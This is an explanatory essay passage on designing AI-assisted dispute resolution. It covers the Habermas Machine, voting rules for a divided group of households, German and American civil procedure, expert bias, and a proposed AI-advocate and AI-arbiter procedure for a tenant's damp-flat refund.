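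Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI. If other courts follow it, they could set aside an AI arbiter's award unless a human had clearly done much of the work, and that work would offset some of the savings from using AI.

### Drafting a statement for a divided group

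The forty households with one repair fund need something other than a judge, because no plan is the correct one. The best-known AI system for such groups is the Habermas Machine, which drafts a statement of what the members of a group have in common. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2024.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how one AI mediator works. Each person writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several group statements, for example 32. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group one or more of the winners. People vote on these statements and criticise the winner, and the system repeats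 the steps to produce a revised version. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

The 2024 trials involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, a figure that *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also cites. The lead was modest, but the system wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. Groups were also less divided after the process. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to its success.

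The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them. After the critiques, the system tended to give minority views more weight than their share, while the drafting system in Jarrett and colleagues' study tended to give them less. Neither tendency would be obvious to a member of the group, who sees only the finished statement.

Agreeing on a statement is also easier than agreeing on a decision. All forty households might endorse "urgent repairs should come first," which could be a useful starting point, but they might still disagree about whether the roof or the boiler is more urgent.

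Later work has tried to deal with some of these limits. Low and colleagues had AI agents take part for their users in Habermolt because people using a mediator still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which few will do for long. Fish and colleagues (2025) worked on choosing several statements instead of one, with guarantees that the selection represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A sizeable minority would then get its own statement instead of a few words in everyone else's.

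*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may work against the free exchange of reasons he did want. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of training data, what to maximise and how to combine opinions all reflect particular ideas about what discussion is for.

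### Can an arbiter be neutral about values?

Neutrality between two parties has a fairly clear meaning. The decision should stay the same if irrelevant facts about the landlord and tenant change. Hu and colleagues tested models in roughly this way. But somebody has to decide which facts are irrelevant. The judges who avoided the damages cap may have thought the woman's injuries mattered, while GPT-5 applied the law without regard to them. Coan and Surden (2025) connect the apparent neutrality of AI legal analysis with a very old hope of removing personal judgment from the law. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen argue that language models cannot fulfil this hope.

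The problem is harder when a group has to choose between values. Suppose 22 of the 40 households are on the upper floors and 18 on the lower floors, and each honestly scores three repair plans from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Score from each of 22 upper households | Score from each of 18 lower households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof first | 7 | 2 | 190 |
| Boiler first | 3 | 10 | 246 |
| Patch both | 5 | 5 | 200 |

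If the arbiter takes a vote, the roof wins 22 to 18. If it adds up the scores, the boiler wins. If it tries to make the worst-off household as well off as possible, it should choose to patch both. All three rules treat every household identically, so neutrality between households can't settle which plan is fair.

The choice of rule also affects whether people have reason to answer honestly. If the upper households know that the arbiter adds up scores, they can claim that the roof is worth 10 to them and the boiler nothing. The roof's total then rises to 256, the boiler's falls to 180, and the roof wins. In an earlier version of the Habermas Machine, researchers experimented with rules that add up or compare people's scores. The later version uses rankings, and Tessler and colleagues note that scores may reward people who overstate how strongly they feel. Rankings remove that temptation, though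 they can still reward tactical answers, and they discard the information that the lower households care more about the boiler than the upper ones do about the roof.

Tessler and colleagues see the explicit voting rule as an advantage, because a designer can adjust it openly, for instance to give minorities more weight. This is certainly better than hiding the choice inside a language model. But in this example, whoever sets the rule effectively chooses between the roof, the boiler and the patches. The residents could keep that power by agreeing on the rule themselves, preferably before anyone knows what will break.

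## Can advocates and an active arbiter be combined?

Advocates and an investigating arbiter can work in the same procedure. Parisi models adversarial and inquisitorial procedure as the two ends of a scale, and Cavallini and Cirillo (2024) argue that the two systems are not mutually exclusive. In German civil courts, the best-known mixture, each side can have a lawyer, but the judge decides which evidence to hear and questions the witnesses first.

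### How much does a German judge investigate?

The American law professor John Langbein argued for this mixture in a 1985 article, *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure*. *The German Advantage Revisited* (Bohlander, 1998) summarises and corrects it from a German judge's point of view. In Langbein's account, the judge leads the search for facts, while the lawyers argue for their clients, suggest lines of inquiry, name witnesses and add questions. The court holds as many hearings as it needs, so a party surprised by new evidence can answer it at the next one. The judge can also take the issues in a sensible order. In the damp flat case, the court would first hear evidence about where the water came from. If the laundry was to blame, nobody would have to pay for evidence about the size of the refund.

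Ronald Allen and three colleagues replied in 1988 that Langbein had too little detail and data to support these conclusions. Prahl's *Beware of Judging a Book just by its Cover* quotes their complaint that "it would be useful to know how the process actually works". Allen and his colleagues thought a judge in charge of the evidence might form an opinion too early, and asked how the judge could know at the start which issue would decide the case. They also cited research suggesting that German judges can distort testimony when they dictate a summary of it for the record.

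Prahl and Bohlander have both worked as judges in Germany, and they describe much less investigation by the court than Langbein did. The parties have to name their evidence, and Bohlander says a court will almost never investigate on its own, partly because this could look like bias. Bernstein's *Whose Advantage After All?* (1988) adds that the judge can't call a witness whom neither party has named, and generally has to accept any fact the parties don't dispute, even one the judge disbelieves. But the judge can order an inspection or an expert's opinion without being asked. A German judge could therefore send somebody to the flat with a moisture meter, but couldn't call the landlord's plumber unless one side had named the plumber as a witness.

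German judges do more to help the parties present their own cases. They have to point out important gaps in the evidence and give the parties a chance to fill them. If the tenant claimed a refund but gave no evidence of the amount, the judge would have to warn the tenant before rejecting the claim for that reason. Prahl explains that one purpose of this duty is to stop differences in skill and diligence from putting a party at a disadvantage. But the judge may not suggest an entirely new claim or defence.

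The duty to warn may also make advocates less diligent. Bohlander never saw a lawyer search for evidence the client didn't already know about. Lawyers tended to assume that the court would tell them if it needed more. Dewatripont and Tirole wanted partisans because partisans have a reason to search. Bohlander's account is one judge's experience from the 1990s, but it suggests that an active arbiter may weaken that reason in any mixed procedure.

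### The same accident under two procedures

Bernstein notes that no data existed comparing how often American and German courts got cases wrong. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a 1997 class at Harvard Law School, where students tried the same simulated car accident case under both procedures. Murray, who taught the class and acted as the judge, reports these figures in *A Comparative Law Experiment* (1998).

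| | American procedure | German procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked by the plaintiff's lawyer | 32.5 | 8.7 |
| Hours worked by the defendant's lawyer | 32.0 | 10.5 |
| Hours worked by the presiding judge | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Damages awarded | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Amount the plaintiff kept | $6,517 | $10,000 |

The German procedure saved the lawyers a combined 45 hours or so and added less than one hour to the presiding judge's work. Most of the saving came from preparing for the final hearing, where the judges asked most of the questions. Murray estimated some of the other hours. The plaintiff kept more under German rules because the loser there pays the winner's lawyer, whereas Murray assumed that the American lawyer would take a third of the award.

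The matching awards are weak evidence about accuracy. The same students played the witnesses and fact-finders in both trials, and Murray draws no general conclusion from a single case. The student who played the plaintiff trusted the German-style judges less because their questions seemed sceptical. An AI arbiter might earn more trust by explaining why it was asking each question.

### Who hires the expert

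In the German procedure, the court normally appoints the experts. This is meant to prevent the bias that can arise when each side hires its own. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

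The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations, according to the summary in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013). If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap that large would put the average prosecution score above about 80 percent of defence scores. Studies of real cases had found similar patterns but couldn't rule out other explanations, such as lawyers choosing experts who already agreed with them, whereas in this study both sides scored identical files. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* reports that Murrie thinks most of these experts sincerely try to be objective, so punishing dishonesty would probably not remove the bias.

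Telling experts to be more balanced may not work either. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, had 159 people trained in assessing witnesses judge a child's account of sexual abuse. They told each participant, at random, that the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court had hired them. The overall credibility ratings didn't differ significantly, but participants hired by the defence put more weight on evidence against the child's account than those hired by the alleged victim's side. Requiring half the participants to compare the possible explanations in a grid made no significant difference.

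These results are a reason to change who hires the expert, although a neutral expert can still be wrong. Allen and colleagues warned that court-appointed experts could become "secret judges". In Germany the parties can question the expert and ask for a second one, which gives their advocates a useful job. A court can also hear both sides' experts together, as Australian courts often do, so that each has to answer the other. This should make their disagreements clearer, but the bias that Murrie and colleagues found could remain because each side still hires its own expert.

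It would be easy to test whether AI has the same bias. Researchers could give copies of one model the same photographs and moisture readings, tell half that they work for the landlord and half that they work for the tenant, and ask each how much of the damp came through the wall. Otzipka and Volbert note that in the human studies the effect was stronger on the less standardised of Murrie's two scales. A court might therefore have somebody neutral take the moisture readings and let the advocates interpret them.

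### Evidence that one side would rather hide

A neutral expert can't assess an email that the landlord never hands over. A duty to disclose unfavourable evidence deals with this problem directly. It should help most when only the party who should lose knows the decisive fact, which is the situation where the adversarial procedure did badly in Block and colleagues' experiment.

The American version of this duty is discovery. The research institute IAALS (2011), drawing on surveys of lawyers and judges, identified it as a likely cause of cost and delay. Germany has no equivalent stage before trial. Parties there must state the facts fully and truthfully, and the judge can order them to produce particular documents. This is cheaper, but the judge may not know which documents to ask for.

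AI advocates could make broad disclosure more affordable by reading the documents quickly, but they can't read an email that the landlord has deleted. An arbiter with power to order further searches could ask the plumber's firm for its copy. Thomas describes proposals by the Australian judge Ray Finkelstein that would give judges some similar powers. Judges could call witnesses themselves when justice requires it and, in some cases, appoint an independent examiner to question witnesses before the trial. The Housing Conditions Court's inspectors can already look beyond what the parties raise.

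Disclosure should probably cover documents but not what people tell their advocates. If the tenant's advocate had to report everything the tenant said about drying laundry, the tenant might stop confiding in it and so get worse advice. The inspector could still look for signs of condensation.

### Equal advocates, with limits

Disclosure doesn't help much if only one side can explain what the documents mean. Public funding can give everybody an advocate, and the example of Philadelphia's public defenders suggests that salaries and investigators can make those advocates good. But Thomas points out that even with full legal aid, some lawyers would be better than others at cross-examination. AI could remove much of that difference, since a government can give both sides the same model.

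Germany pays the legal fees of people who can't afford a lawyer, but only if their case has a reasonable prospect of success. Prahl notes that the court hearing the case decides this, so the judge has to form a view of the case early. If AI advocates were cheap enough, the government could give one to everybody and drop this test.

Spending limits are meant to stop the race in which each side pays to cancel out the other's efforts. German law sets a scale of lawyers' fees based on the size of the claim, and the loser repays the winner only at that rate. Murray calculated that the scale would allow about $1,320 for each side in a dispute over $15,000. This is a weak limit because a rich client can still agree to pay a lawyer more. Fixed fees can also encourage lawyers to do less. According to Bohlander, they earn the same fee whether they settle before the witnesses testify or sit through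 the testimony.

A limit on length may be easier to enforce, and a length limit helped in the AI debate experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. But a limit needs the support of appeal courts. German judges can exclude late evidence. Bohlander explains that appeal courts overturned so many of these decisions that most judges stopped trying.

### A design for the damp flat

These devices could fit together in a procedure for the tenant who wants a £600 refund. It might work like this:

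1. A public body gives the tenant and the landlord the same AI model as an advocate, with the same amount of computing. What they tell their advocates stays private.
2. Both sides put their relevant documents into a shared file, including the ones that hurt their case.
3. An AI arbiter from a different developer lists what is missing. It can send an inspector to the flat and ask other people, such as contractors, for records.
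4. Each advocate comments on the evidence in up to 500 words. Both then see a draft decision and have another 200 words to point out mistakes.
5. The arbiter decides and gives its reasons. Either side can appeal to a person.

Suppose the landlord's file contains a plumber's invoice but no report. The arbiter asks the plumber's firm for one and receives the email about the cracked pipe. The inspector finds most of the damp near the pipe, but also some condensation where the tenant dries laundry. The arbiter could award £450, because it doesn't have to choose between the two advocates' accounts.

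The whole combination is untested, so any claim about its accuracy is a guess. Khan and colleagues' results give some support to the shared file, and the design leaves out a long exchange of rebuttals because of Elasky and colleagues' results. Unlike the American Arbitration Association's service, this design shows the parties a draft decision. That should give their advocates a chance to catch errors, but this is also an inference.

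The arbiter comes from a different developer because copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Models from different developers may too, especially if they learned from similar texts. The public body could measure how often this happens by giving both models old cases in which a builder later opened the wall and found the cause.

The appeal is meant to catch mistakes that all the AI systems miss. Since 2002, German appeal courts have generally had to accept the first court's findings of fact unless there are specific reasons to doubt them. That saves money, but a new AI arbiter has no comparable record to justify such trust. So at first, the person hearing the appeal should be free to reconsider all the evidence, and should perhaps read it before seeing the AI's reasons.

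Human work is expensive, so the cost per case depends on how often people appeal. Suppose each case requires £10 of computing and a £60 inspection, and an appeal adds £150. If one case in ten goes to appeal, the average cost is £85. If appeals are free and AI advocates always recommend one, the average rises to £220, more than the cost of two lawyers at £100 each. A £50 fee would make an appeal unattractive to a tenant with less than about an 8 percent chance of winning £600, but it could also stop a tenant with a strong case and no savings from appealing.

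The forty households would need a different mixture, because no inspector can tell them whether to repair the roof before the boiler. Each household could have an advocate, and a neutral coordinator could propose repair plans under a rule the residents had chosen. Lead agents and checks for unread messages helped some of the AI teams and might help here too.

### Who would keep the two sides equal?

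Giving both sides the same model doesn't guarantee that they get equally good advocates. The model might argue better for landlords because its training data contained more of their lawyers' work. The public body could test for this by staging disputes in which it knew the cause of the damp and checking whether tenants in the right won as often as landlords in the right. The body would also need to be independent of the government, especially where a council owns the flat, because otherwise one of the parties would be supplying both advocates and the arbiter.

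Help from outside the procedure is a harder problem. The court can insist that only the official advocates write to the arbiter, but it can't easily stop the landlord from asking a stronger model what to tell their official advocate. AI detectors wouldn't solve this, because the landlord can put the advice into their own words. A company with 500 flats could also use better AI to write its leases and decide which records to keep, long before any dispute.

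In the dispute over the damp flat, this advantage may be fairly small, because the arbiter can get the main evidence whatever the landlord spends. Outside help could matter much more in a dispute over a complicated contract. A ban on outside help would be hard to enforce, so the public body would probably do better to keep improving the model it gives to everyone. It could measure the remaining gap by letting one side in some of its staged disputes use the strongest model on the market.
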